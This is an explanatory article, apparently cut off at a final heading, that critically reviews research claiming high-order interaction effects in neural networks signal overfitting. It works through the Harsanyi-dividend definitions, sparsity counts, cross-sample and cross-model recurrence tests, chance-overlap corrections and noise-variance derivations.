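# Interaction order and complexity as signs of overfitting in neural networks

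## What an interaction is and how its order is measured

People train a neural network on one set of examples but judge it by its generalisation, which is how well it does on examples it has never seen. A network overfits when it learns patterns in the training data that do not help on new data, such as a watermark that happens to appear on most of the horse photographs. Researchers usually measure overfitting by the loss gap, which is the test loss minus the training loss. The training loss is the network's average error on the data it learned from, and the test loss is its average error on data that the researchers held back.

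A network can perform well despite a wide gap between its training and test loss. In the classical picture, test error falls and then rises again as a model grows more complex. But *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) recounts that test error can fall a second time once a network is big enough to fit every training example exactly. Such a network has a training loss near zero, so almost any error on new data gives it a positive gap. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) classes these networks as good fits that people call overfitted only because of the gap, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) adopts the name "benign interpolation" because "overfitting" already suggests bad generalisation. This matters because research on interactions measures overfitting by the loss gap. In *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN* (DNN is short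 for deep neural network), Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) saw the gap widen while test accuracy was still rising.

The claim under examination is that overfitting can be traced to particular parts of a network's output. Simple algebra can split the output on one input into a sum of effects, called interactions, each of which belongs to a particular set of words, image patches or other parts of the input. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, reported that interactions among many parts carry a higher risk of overfitting than interactions among few. Later papers made stronger claims. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, treat overfitting as starting when a network begins to learn interactions among many parts. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying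 and Analyzing the Generalization Power of a DNN*, call the learning of interactions that fail to carry over to new data the direct cause of the gap between training and test loss. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) is more careful. It hypothesises that the interactions that generalise are strongest for single variables and weaken as the sets grow, while those that do not generalise are concentrated at medium sizes.

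Most of this work comes from one group, led by Quanshi Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. By 2024, Ren and colleagues had counted more than 30 papers on interactions that their group had written within three years. The papers share most of their definitions, so these are worth going through slowly.

### Masking and the output score

An input variable is one unit of the input that an experimenter can mask, such as a word, an image patch, or a cluster of points in a 3D scan. Masking replaces the variable with a fixed baseline value meant to carry no information. The baseline is often the variable's average over many samples. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, choose the baseline according to the type of input. For a language model, they replace a phrase's embedding (the list of numbers that represents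 it inside the model) with a neutral one. For an image network, they overwrite a block of early-layer features with a fixed vector. For a 3D object, they move all the points of the masked part to the object's centre.

Each variable is either masked or unmasked, so an input with n variables has 2^n masked versions, counting the unmasked original. An input with ten variables has 1,024.

The method also needs a single number from the network for each version. This number is written v(T) when only the variables in the set T are unmasked, and v(∅) when all variables are masked. For classification, v is usually the log-odds of the true class, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the network gives to that class. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 give log-odds of 0, about 2.2 and about 4.6. For a language model, v uses the next token (a word or piece of a word) that the model predicts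 instead of the true class.

### AND interactions

An AND interaction is an effect on the output that appears only when every variable in a set is unmasked. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, illustrate it with the sentence "sit down and take it easy". The words "take", "it" and "easy" together mean "calm down", and no two of them do. If a network has picked up the phrase, then showing it all three words should move the output by more than the single words and the pairs can account for. The formula measures that surplus:

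I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), summed over every subset T of S

Here |S| is the number of variables in S, and the subsets include S itself and the empty set. For a single variable the formula gives v(1) − v(∅), the change from unmasking that variable alone. For a pair it gives v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅), and for three variables it gives v(123) − v(12) − v(13) − v(23) + v(1) + v(2) + v(3) − v(∅). The signs alternate as in the inclusion-exclusion rule, which is used to count the members of overlapping groups without counting anyone twice.

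The quantity comes from cooperative game theory, in which players form coalitions and each coalition can earn a certain sum. *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015) dates it to work by the economist John Harsanyi in 1959, though papers on networks usually cite his *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game* (1963). A coalition's "Harsanyi dividend" is what it earns minus the dividends of all the smaller coalitions within it. The same formula applies to a network, with input variables as the players and the network's output as the earnings.

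### An example with three words

Suppose a network reads a three-word input and returns the outputs in the second column below.

| Unmasked words | Output v | Calculation | Effect I |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | | |
| 1 | 1 | 1 − 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 − 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 − 4 − 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 − 0 | 1 |

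Words 1 and 2 each add 1 to the output on their own. Together they add 4, which is 2 more than the sum of their single effects, so the pair has an effect of 2. Word 3 adds nothing alone or with only one of the other words, but it raises the output from 4 to 5 when both are visible. No smaller set explains this increase, so the set of all three words has an effect of 1.

The effects sum to 1 + 1 + 0 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 5, which is the output on the full input. The remaining effects also sum to the output when words are masked. With word 3 masked, the effects of word 1, word 2 and their pair remain, and they sum to 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, as in the table.

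Effects can also be negative. If the output on the full input were 3 instead of 5, every other row would stay the same and the effect of the three words together would be −1. Word 3 would then be something like "not" or "hardly", which weakens the combined meaning of the first two words.

### Why the effects always add up

The sums come out right for any function at all, and it is easy to see why. Dehez gives the definition in a step-by-step form: the effect of a set is its output minus the effects of all the smaller sets inside it. (Harsanyi's games start from v(∅) = 0; for a network one subtracts v(∅) as well.) Whatever the smaller sets leave unexplained, the procedure books to the set itself. So for every set S,

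v(S) = v(∅) + the sum of I(T) over all non-empty subsets T of S

This is the matching identity, which the papers call the universal matching property. Li and Zhang add that the Harsanyi dividend is the only measure of AND effects that satisfies it. There are 2^n outputs and, counting v(∅) with the effects, 2^n numbers on the other side, so the two lists contain the same information.

The effects would rebuild every entry in the second column of the table even if those entries were random numbers, so the identity holds for an untrained network as well as a trained one. The identity is useful because it guarantees that researchers lose no information when they replace the outputs with effects, but it is not evidence that the network has learned anything in particular about a given set of words.

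### OR interactions

Some patterns fit an OR interaction better than an AND interaction. An OR interaction is an effect on the output that appears when at least one variable in a set is unmasked. In another of Li and Zhang's sentences, "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", either adjective is enough to make the review negative.

Say that "boring" alone, "disappointing" alone and the two together all push the output to −2. AND effects can describe this, but clumsily: −2 for the first word, −2 for the second, and +2 for the pair to undo the double counting. One OR effect of −2 does the same job. Its formula is

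I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(N∖T), summed over every subset T of S

where N is the set of all the variables and N∖T is what remains visible after masking T. The AND formula begins with everything masked and uncovers variables, and the OR formula begins with the full input and covers them up. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs*, point out that an OR interaction becomes an AND interaction if one swaps the meanings of "masked" and "unmasked".

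In practice, researchers want both AND and OR interactions, so they split the output into two parts, v = v_and + v_or, and apply each formula to its own part. The network does not determine this split. The usual method gives each part half of v, then adds an adjustable amount to one part and subtracts it from the other for every masked version of the input. A computer searches for the amounts that minimize the sum of all absolute effects. This criterion favors short explanations, and it affects which orders are found, as do the choices of variables and baselines.

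### Order and salience

The order of an interaction is the number of input variables in its set, |S|. In the three-word example, the pair's effect of 2 has order two, and the final effect of 1 has order three. The literature uses order to measure an interaction's complexity.

Order measures complexity only in the narrow sense of how many input variables a network combines. Zhou and colleagues compare a small ball and a large ball in a photograph. A person recognises both equally easily, but the large ball covers more pixels. A network that checks whether all those pixels share one colour has to combine more variables, so the large ball's pattern has a higher order.

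Orders also differ in how many sets they contain. Ten variables form 10 sets of order one, 45 of order two, 252 of order five and one of order ten. If effects were spread randomly across sets, most would have medium order. To describe how a network's effects are distributed over the orders, researchers add up the absolute effects at each order, often keeping positive and negative effects separate. In the three-word example, orders one and two each have a strength of 2 and order three has a strength of 1.

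Most papers then keep only the salient interactions, which are those whose absolute effect exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the example has four salient interactions out of a possible seven. Zhou and colleagues set the threshold at 5% of the largest effect on the sample. Ren and colleagues, in their 2024 study of training, use 3% of the average distance between the outputs on a full input and a fully masked one. Zhang, Ren and Lou use 2% of that distance in their 2026 paper.

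### How few interactions a network needs

Sparsity means that only a few of the possible effects are salient. Unlike the matching identity, sparsity is an empirical claim, so researchers had to test it by counting the salient effects.

The broadest count, from August 2026, is by Zhang, Ren and Lou, who tested image classifiers, the 3D object classifier PointNet, and language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used ten variables per input, or nine for PointNet, which gives 2,048 possible AND and OR effects per sample (1,024 for PointNet). The average number of salient interactions per sample ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models, and larger models were not noticeably more or less sparse than smaller ones. The researchers then tried to rebuild the network's output on every masked version of the input using only the 100 strongest effects. The R-squared, the share of the variation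 that the rebuilt outputs capture, was about 0.997.

Some of the sparsity in those numbers must come from the fitting procedure, which minimizes the total of absolute effects and allows errors in the rebuilt outputs of up to 2%, the same value used as the threshold for salience. The procedure probably doesn't explain most of it, because older counts that used only AND effects, with no split to tune, also found sparse effects. Zhou and colleagues found that 80 to 95% of effects were almost zero in small networks. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, took ten words from each of 1,000 sentences and found about 30 to 50 salient interactions per sentence, out of 1,024, in three language models.

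A second limit is the number of variables. The full calculation on a hundred words would take 2^100 masked versions, which is too many to run. The 2026 experiments on images divide an early feature map into 25 blocks, mask only the ten with the highest average activation and leave the other fifteen visible. For text, the researchers pick out meaningful phrases by hand. The results therefore describe how a network combines ten chosen pieces while the rest of the input stays fixed.

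There is a proof of sparsity too, but it comes with conditions. Ren, Gao and colleagues derive an upper limit on the number of salient interactions from three assumptions:

- interactions above some order M have no effect;
- the average output rises as more variables become visible;
- the average output does not collapse too steeply when variables disappear (the permitted drop follows a polynomial).

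The second assumption held for 84.5 to 89.9% of the sentences, depending on the model. The other sentences had more salient interactions, about 43 to 80 on average, which is still few out of 1,024. The first assumption excludes the highest-order interactions, partly because an interaction among, say, 100 variables would usually count as an overfitted pattern of a kind that networks do not commonly learn. Since the theorem assumes these interactions are absent, it can't be evidence that networks avoid such patterns.

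The 2026 version drops that assumption. It assumes only that the average output rises smoothly with the number of visible variables. The limit it derives still depends on how far positive and negative effects of the same order cancel. Effects that offset each other don't show up in averages, so the theory does not rule out a network with a great many of them. Zhang, Ren and Lou measured the cancellation instead. They summed the signed effects at each order and compared the size of what remained with the total of all absolute effects. The ratio averaged 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image networks, so a good deal cancels, but not enough to make the limit useless.

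Sparsity can also fail completely, and Ren, Gao and colleagues list several cases. Random noise in the output gives every set a non-zero effect. So does a rule that makes the output +1 when an odd number of variables is visible and −1 when the number is even. With three variables, each single variable then has an effect of 2, each pair −4 and the triple 8, so the largest effect is also the one of highest order. The matching identity still holds exactly: −1 + 6 − 12 + 8 = 1.

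## Whether interactions recur in new samples and in other models

A strong interaction effect on one photograph may come from a pattern the network has learned, or it may be a by-product of the formula, which returns effects for any function. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, proposed to distinguish the two by checking whether interactions recur. If the network has learned a real pattern, the same interaction should appear on other samples of the class, shift the output in the same direction, and appear in other networks trained for the same task.

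Li and Zhang give an example from PointNet, a 3D object classifier. On all five motorbikes they show, the light, the front wheel and the middle frame together raised the score for "motorbike", while the handle, the front wheel and the front frame together usually lowered it. They found recurring interactions in most of the tasks they tried, but could not prove that interactions must recur. They also describe extreme cases in which a network learns no recurring interactions.

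The work on overfitting adds the claim that low-order interactions recur more than high-order ones. Researchers have tested this by comparing one network's effects on training and test samples, and by comparing two networks on the same sample.

### Comparing training samples with test samples

Zhou and colleagues keep one network and change the samples. They work through one class and one order at a time:

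1. Take training samples of one class, such as images of the digit 3, and compute the effect of every set of the chosen order on each of them.
2. Average each set's effect over those samples. With ten variables and order two, this gives a list of 45 averages.
3. Do the same for test samples of the class.
4. Split each list into a positive part and a negative part, so that an average of −1 becomes 0 in the positive part and 1 in the negative part.
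5. Compare the two lists entry by entry. Add up the smaller number of each pair, add up the larger number of each pair, and divide the first sum by the second.

This result, the Jaccard similarity, equals 1 if the two lists are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The researchers then average it over the classes.

In a small example, set A has an average effect of +2 on the training samples and +1 on the test samples, while set B has an average effect of −1 on the training samples and +1 on the test samples.

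| | A, positive part | B, positive part | A, negative part | B, negative part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| Test | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Smaller | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Larger | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The similarity is 1/4. Set A's effect keeps its sign but halves in size. Set B's effect changes sign, so it adds nothing to the numerator and 2 to the denominator. If B's effect were also −1 on the test samples, the similarity would be 2/3.

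The similarity score depends on the strength of the effects as well as their direction. If every test effect were half its training effect, the similarity would be 1/2, even though the pattern of effects had not changed. Networks tend to be more confident on samples they have trained on, so some loss of similarity is likely at every order. The overfitting claim is about how much faster the similarity drops as the order rises.

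Zhou and colleagues ran the comparison on five networks. Two were plain seven-layer networks trained on tables of census records and television news features. The other three were the image classifiers AlexNet, VGG-11 and ResNet-20, trained on the handwritten digits in MNIST. Low-order interactions usually had more similar averages in training and test samples than high-order interactions did. The paper plots this result as curves but doesn't give a number for how much the similarity drops.

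Three later papers repeated the test, and in all three the similarity fell with order. In their 2024 paper, Zhang, Lin and colleagues used the small classifier LeNet on MNIST, VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and VGG-13 on both CUB200-2011 (photographs of birds) and Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes). To save computing time, they averaged over the first ten classes only. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, added a language model, BERT-Tiny, which they trained to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* tested image classifiers again, including AlexNet. All three papers come from the same group as the original and use largely the same method.

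*Revisiting* changes one step by separating positive from negative effects on each sample before averaging, whereas the other papers average first. The difference matters for an interaction that adds 1 to the output on half the samples and subtracts 1 on the other half. Averaging first gives 0, so the interaction drops out of the comparison. Separating first gives 0.5 on the positive side and 0.5 on the negative side, in training and test samples alike, so the interaction counts as a perfect match although nobody could predict its direction. Under both definitions, similarity fell as order increased, so the trend doesn't depend on this choice.

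### How the similarity can fall without any overfitting

A more serious problem is that an average over a limited number of samples is partly due to chance, especially for interactions that appear rarely. High orders, except the very highest, have many more possible sets than low orders, so each particular set may appear in only a few samples.

Suppose a network treats training and test images exactly alike, so it does not overfit at all. On each image it has five salient interactions of order one and ten of order five, which fall on random sets and all have the same strength and sign. Suppose we take 50 training images and 50 test images, since Zhang, Cheng and colleagues typically average over 50 samples.

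| | Order one | Order five |
|---|---|---|
| Possible sets | 10 | 252 |
| Salient interactions per image (assumed) | 5 | 10 |
| Share of images on which a given set is salient | 50% | 4% |
| Expected similarity | about 0.85 | about 0.45 |

A given set of order one is salient on about 25 of the 50 training images and about 25 of the test images, and these counts rarely differ by much. A given set of order five is salient on about two images in each group, but the counts could easily be three and one, or two and none. The similarity between training and test images therefore falls by almost half from order one to order five, and overfitting does not cause the drop.

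Zhou and colleagues found that the effects of larger sets are also more sensitive to noise in the input, which makes their averages even less reliable. Unrelated effects still have an expected similarity above zero, because half of the pairs agree in sign by chance. If the averages in both lists are drawn independently from the same bell curve centered on zero, the expected similarity is about 0.17 at every order.

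One could separate rarity from overfitting by dividing the training samples of a class into two halves and computing the similarity between the halves at each order. The network was trained on both halves, so any drop in similarity at higher orders must come from rarity and noise. Only the additional drop between training and test samples would be evidence of overfitting. The experiments above only compare training samples with test samples, so their curves reflect both rarity and overfitting.

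### When two interactions count as the same

Averaging an interaction over many samples requires deciding what counts as the same interaction in each one. This is easy in a table, where a pair of columns such as age and education means the same thing in every row.

In an image the variables are usually positions. Zhang, Lin and colleagues lay an 8 × 8 grid over an early layer of the network and pick ten patches at random from the central 6 × 6 region (7 × 7 and 5 × 5 for the digits). A pair of patches that covers a beak and a wing in one photograph may cover a branch and the sky in the next. Even if the network could recognise a beak together with a wing in every photograph, the effect would land on different patches whenever the bird moved. A single central patch is likely to show some part of the bird in most photographs, but six patches will seldom cover the same six parts twice. High-order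 interactions would then look less consistent because the bird's position varies between photographs.

Interactions are even harder to compare across samples when the inputs are sentences. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues pick ten meaningful words at random from each review. The third and fifth words picked from one review share only their positions in the list with the third and fifth picked from another. It's hard to know what an average over such pairs measures, so the result for BERT-Tiny adds little evidence.

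The best evidence from the Jaccard test therefore comes from the two networks that Zhou and colleagues trained on tabular data. Each variable in these data has the same meaning in every sample, although the problem of rarity remains.

### A dictionary of common interactions

Marking the parts of each object by hand also keeps the meaning of the variables fixed. In Zhang, Ren and Lou's 2026 experiments, the variables for a face were nine components: forehead, left eye, right eye, nose, left cheek, right cheek, mouth, chin and hair. They took 50 images of people with glasses from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and used a ResNet-50 they had trained to detect glasses. For PointNet, they took 100 motorbikes and divided each into nine parts, such as the seat, the petrol tank and the front wheel.

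They then counted the samples in which each interaction was salient and put the most frequent interactions into a "dictionary". For each sample, they calculated the share of its salient interactions that were in the dictionary. A dictionary of 100 interactions covered 83.0% of the salient interactions on the faces and 68.7% on the motorbikes.

These numbers are far above chance. Nine parts form 511 sets, which makes 1,022 possible AND and OR interactions, so 100 chosen at random would cover about 10% of the salient ones. Choosing the 100 most frequent in the same samples raises the coverage, but not enough to explain the result. If each of the 50 faces had 40 salient interactions scattered at random, the 100 most frequent would cover only a little under a quarter of them.

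But real interactions are not spread evenly across the orders, which weakens the test. Nine parts form nine single sets and 36 pairs. Counting AND and OR separately, there are 90 interactions of order one or two, so a dictionary of 100 can hold them all. If 83% of the salient interactions on a face had order one or two, a dictionary could reach 83% coverage even if each face had its own random selection of these low-order interactions. The test also ignores direction, so an interaction that is salient on two faces counts as a match even if it raises the score on one and lowers it on the other.

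The dictionary test is good evidence that a class of objects shares a limited stock of interactions. Its two percentages pool all the orders, so we can't tell from them whether high-order interactions recur less than low-order ones.

### Training a second network on the held-out data

He and colleagues' 2025 technical report points out that the Jaccard test compares whole distributions and does not assess individual interactions. Searching the test samples for each interaction separately would take a great deal of computation, especially with text, where the same combination of words may rarely recur.

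Their solution is to train a second network on the held-out data. This is the test-trained model, which the papers call the baseline model. Both networks then read the same input with the same variables masked. An interaction from the original network counts as generalisable if it meets two conditions:

- it is also salient in the test-trained model;
- it has the same sign there, so that both networks move towards the true class or both move away from it.

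Two interactions can match only if both are AND interactions or both are OR interactions. The reasoning is that a network trained on the held-out data will have learned the patterns that are useful there. If the original network uses the same pattern on the same image, that pattern probably isn't specific to the original network's training set.

Comparing two networks on the same image avoids the problem of birds appearing in different positions across images, because the third patch has the same content for both networks. It also removes the need to average over a class, so a pattern that appears on one image in fifty can pass the test as easily as one that appears on every image.

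He and colleagues applied the criterion to image classifiers (two VGG and two ResNet networks) and to language models that sort film reviews, including BERT-Large and a version of Llama with eight billion parameters. They use it, among other things, to decide which interactions to remove from a network's output before recomputing its losses. Their report is unfinished in places. In the conclusion they say they have not yet evaluated any model above one billion parameters, but their list of networks contains two. They also write that the evidence that high-order interactions generalise weakly is so far only empirical, and that the claim needs a more rigorous theoretical justification.

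Zhang, Ren and Lou split the training images of Tiny-ImageNet into two halves and trained a VGG-16 on each. They treated one network as the network under study and the other as the test-trained model. For each order, they calculated what share of the summed salient effects in the network under study came from interactions that the other network also had.

After 256 epochs (passes through the training data), over 70% of the effect at order one was shared, compared with 32.75% at order six. Across all orders, 42.7% of the positive effect and 31.6% of the negative effect was shared. Since the share at order one is much higher than these totals, a good part of the network's effect must lie at higher orders by the end of training. After only eight epochs, most of the effect lay at orders one and two, and much of it was already shared.

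The percentages are shares of the total effect, not of the number of interactions. Suppose a network has three interactions of order six, with effects of 3, 1 and 1, and the test-trained model shares only the strongest. The shared effect is then 60%, although the test-trained model lacks two of the three interactions.

Even if these numbers are accurate, order is only a rough guide. Almost a third of the effect at order six passes the test, and up to 30% of the effect at order one fails it. *Revisiting* similarly cautions that its hypothesis describes a general trend across orders and doesn't settle whether any single interaction on a given sample generalises.

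### How much overlap to expect by chance

Two networks will share some interactions by chance, and chance matches are much more likely at low orders than at high ones. With ten variables there are only 20 possible interactions of order one (ten AND and ten OR). If most of these are salient in the test-trained model, almost any order-one interaction in the other network will have a match. At order six there are 420 possible interactions and few are salient, so chance matches are rare.

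Suppose the test-trained model has 12 salient interactions at order one, 80% of them positive, and 10 at order six, half of them positive. These counts are invented but consistent with the totals per sample that Zhang, Ren and Lou measured. The table gives the chance that a positive interaction in the network under study would have a match in the test-trained model if that model's interactions fell on random sets.

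| | Order one | Order six |
|---|---|---|
| Possible interactions | 20 | 420 |
| Salient in the test-trained model (assumed) | 12 | 10 |
| Chance of a match with the same sign | 48% | about 1% |
| Share found in the experiment | over 70% | 32.75% |

Chance alone would produce more than half of the measured overlap at order one, but almost none of it at order six. One way to correct for this is to calculate how much of the distance between chance and perfect agreement the networks cover. They cover (70 − 48) / (100 − 48), or about 42%, at order one and about 32% at order six. This correction shrinks the difference between the orders from 37 percentage points to about ten.

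The exact result depends on the assumed counts, and anyone with the lists of interactions from both networks could calculate the real one. But the raw percentages very likely overstate how well low-order interactions recur compared with high-order ones. An overlap of 33%, when chance alone would produce about 1%, means that many high-order interactions reflect patterns present in both halves of the data.

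Chance may also explain part of the difference between positive and negative effects. Training pushes both networks to raise the score of the true class. If 60% of the salient effects in the test-trained model are positive, a positive interaction that falls on a salient set by chance will match in sign 60% of the time, and a negative one 40% of the time.

He and colleagues report one result that helps check whether interactions pass the test by chance. They found that most interactions in an untrained network, which are random noise, fail it. However, most of an untrained network's interactions are of medium order, so this result provides little evidence about how often order-one interactions pass by chance.

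An interaction can also fail to recur because it is just above the threshold in one network and just below it in the other, even though the two networks hardly differ. Suppose the threshold is 2% of the usual output range and effects vary between networks with a standard deviation of two percentage points. An effect of 10% would then almost always exceed the threshold, while an effect of 3% would exceed it about 69% of the time. If single high-order effects tend to be weaker than single low-order ones, they will fail to recur more often for this reason alone.

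### How far two networks trained on the same data would agree

The network under study and the test-trained model learn from different images, and they may also start from different random parameters. Two networks with different starting parameters will not end up identical even if they train on the same data. An interaction can therefore fail the test because it fits only one half of the images or because it depends on the starting parameters.

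Some evidence suggests that high-order interactions depend heavily on a network's random starting parameters. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues computed the average order of the interactions on each test image, weighted by interaction strength, and called images with a high average "confusing". They trained two networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 from different starting parameters. The networks had similar accuracy, but the images that were confusing for one were mostly not confusing for the other.

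The same paper compares the effect of the starting point with the effect of the data. In one experiment, two ResNet-56 networks trained on the same images but had different parameters in their first nine layers. In another, two such networks shared the parameters of those layers but trained on disjoint sets of 1,000 images. The sets of confusing images were more similar between the networks with shared early layers. Sharing only the first layer was enough to produce similar sets of confusing images.

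These experiments measure the average order of interactions on an image and do not compare individual interactions. The researchers also trained the networks on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to mislead the network, so ordinary training might give a different result. Still, if random starting weights can determine which images have high-order interactions, two networks with different starting weights should differ in many of those interactions regardless of their training data.

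Training a third network on the same half of Tiny-ImageNet as the network under study, but from a new random start, would help separate the effect of new data from variation between training runs. The test-trained model shares 32.75% of the effect at order six. If the third network shared 35%, new data would explain almost none of the loss, and the low figure would mostly measure variation between training runs. If it shared 80%, the data would explain most of the loss, and the authors' reading would be right.

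An interaction that depends on the random start can still be useful. One network might recognise a bird by its beak and wing, and another by its beak and tail. Both patterns would fail the test, even though they would work well on new photographs. A successful match shows that two networks learned the same pattern from separate images. A failed match is weaker evidence, because the pattern could be overfitted or just one of several good solutions.

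He and colleagues partly address this by using more than one test-trained model. In an ablation, they vary the number of these models, k, and count an interaction as generalisable if it passes with at least one of them. They compare how the shared and unshared interactions are distributed across orders for each k. They consider it an open problem whether an interaction that matches only one of the models truly generalises.

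Under this rule, the shared amount can only grow as k rises, because each new model is another chance for an interaction to match. This helps with the random start, since a useful pattern that one test-trained model missed by chance may appear in the next. But it also makes lucky matches more likely. With the invented counts above and five models that match independently, the chance of at least one lucky match would rise from 48% to 96% at order one, and from about 1% to about 6% at order six. Nearly every interaction of order one would then pass. Requiring a match with most of the models would be stricter and would still allow a single miss.

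### Comparing language models

Zhang, Ren and Lou also looked for shared interactions in large language models from different developers. They compared Qwen2.5-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its R1 model. They also compared Phi-4 with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Both models in a pair read the same prompt, and the researchers tracked the score of the next token that both models ranked first. They counted an AND interaction as shared if it was salient in both models with the same sign.

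The models shared a high proportion of their interactions, especially at orders one and two. The researchers draw no strong conclusion about orders eight to ten because they found so few interactions there. The orders that matter most for the claim about complexity therefore remain largely untested in language models.

The choice of token makes agreement more likely because it excludes every case where the two models would have continued the prompt differently. The extraction method can also affect agreement, since the split between AND and OR is adjustable and the same pattern could appear as an AND interaction in one model and an OR interaction in the other. In 2024, Chen and colleagues designed a method for extracting interactions that generalise across models. Any such method has to distinguish real agreement from agreement created by choosing the two splits to fit each other.

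Overlap between language models is also weaker evidence about overfitting than the Tiny-ImageNet experiment, in which the two networks had no training images in common. Language models learn from huge collections of text that probably overlap a great deal. If two models have memorised the same famous sentence, they may well share the high-order interaction that completes it. That interaction would pass the test despite being useless on a new sentence.

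## Why the effects of larger sets are less stable

Zhou and colleagues attribute the weak recurrence of high-order interactions to their instability. Two photographs of the same kind of bird always differ in small ways. If small differences can turn a large set's effect from positive to negative, its effect on one photograph doesn't reliably predict its effect on another. It's hard to say how much this instability has to do with overfitting, because part of it comes from the formula that defines an interaction and would be there whatever the network had learned.

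### Noise in the output

The AND formula adds or subtracts one output for every subset of S. The effect of one variable therefore depends on 2 outputs, the effect of five variables on 32, and the effect of ten variables on 1,024.

Suppose that each output is off by a small random amount with variance s², and that these errors are independent of each other. The variances of independent errors add up, whether the formula adds the outputs or subtracts them, so

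variance of I(S) = 2^|S| · s²

The variance is 2s² at order one and 1,024s² at order ten. If the error in each output has a standard deviation of s, the error in the effect has a standard deviation of about 1.4s at order one and 32s at order ten. Ren and colleagues prove this law in their 2024 study of training and use it in a regression model.

"Noise" here means any small irregularity in the outputs of trained networks, such as an odd response to a photograph with half its patches missing, or a slight difference between two networks that have learned the same patterns. It usually doesn't mean random variation between runs, because a trained network normally gives the same output every time it reads the same masked input.

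In the three-word example from earlier, if the output for words 1 and 2 were 4.1 instead of 4, the pair's effect would rise from 2 to 2.1, and the effect of the three words together would fall from 1 to 0.9. With ten variables, an error in the output for one pair changes the effects of that pair and of all 255 larger sets that contain it.

The law assumes that the errors are independent. An error that is the same in all the outputs cancels out of every effect. An error that is a sum of separate contributions from the visible variables changes only the effects of order one. Two masked versions of an image that differ by a single patch look similar, so their errors are probably partly shared. The variance may then grow more slowly than the law predicts.

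Geneticists use the same formula to study how mutations combine in a protein. The original protein corresponds to the fully masked input, and each mutation corresponds to a variable that can be switched on. In *The Context-Dependence of Mutations*, Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan (2016) apply the formula to four mutations in a potassium channel, using published measurements of the energy needed to open the channel. From the errors of the individual measurements, they calculate average errors of 0.26 for single mutations, 0.42 for pairs, 0.60 for triples and 0.81 for all four together. From pairs upwards, each added mutation multiplies the error by about 1.4, as the law predicts. But the effect of all four mutations together is 19.07, more than twenty times its error, so a high-order effect can still be strong enough to distinguish from measurement error.

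### Noise in the input

The second derivation adds the noise to the input. An AND interaction behaves like a product with one factor for each variable in the set. Each factor is 1 when its variable has its original value and 0 when the variable is masked, so masking a single variable makes the product 0.

Now add a random amount to each variable, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation d. If the distance between the original value and the masked value is a, the factor becomes 1 + ε/a, where ε is the amount added. Its average is still 1, and the average of its square is 1 + d²/a². For |S| independent factors these averages multiply, so the product has

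- an average of 1;
- an average square of (1 + d²/a²)^|S|;
- a variance of (1 + d²/a²)^|S| − 1.

The variance of the interaction is this number times the square of its original effect. *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2023) states the formula in this form, building on Zhou and colleagues' proof. The table gives the variance for an interaction with an original effect of 1.

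| Order | Strong noise (d/a = 0.5) | Weak noise (d/a = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| 5 | 2.05 | 0.0126 |
| 10 | 8.31 | 0.0253 |

Both papers describe the growth as exponential, which is algebraically correct, but the growth only looks exponential when the noise is large compared with the distance to the masked value. Under weak noise, the variance at order ten is about ten times the variance at order one, because the noise disturbs ten times as many variables.

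The derivation assumes that the noise is Gaussian and independent for each variable, whereas real images of an object differ in texture and shape, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. The proof also masks variables in an unusual way. It moves each variable a fixed distance a towards its average, rather than replacing it with the average, so that every variable has the same ratio d/a.

The biggest assumption is about the network itself. A real interaction is a weighted sum of many products rather than a single one. The proof obtains this sum from a Taylor expansion of the output, which rewrites a smooth function as a sum of powers and products. Zhou and colleagues assume that the terms belonging to one set are roughly positively correlated, so that their variances do not cancel. The expansion itself is doubtful for networks such as AlexNet and VGG, because their units, called ReLUs, make the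 raw class scores piecewise linear. An expansion around the masked input describes only the piece on which it starts.

The two derivations also give different answers about which sets are unstable. The disturbance from input noise scales with the effect, so a set with no effect stays at zero. Independent noise in the output disturbs all sets of a given order equally, including those with no effect.

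### What the experiments measured

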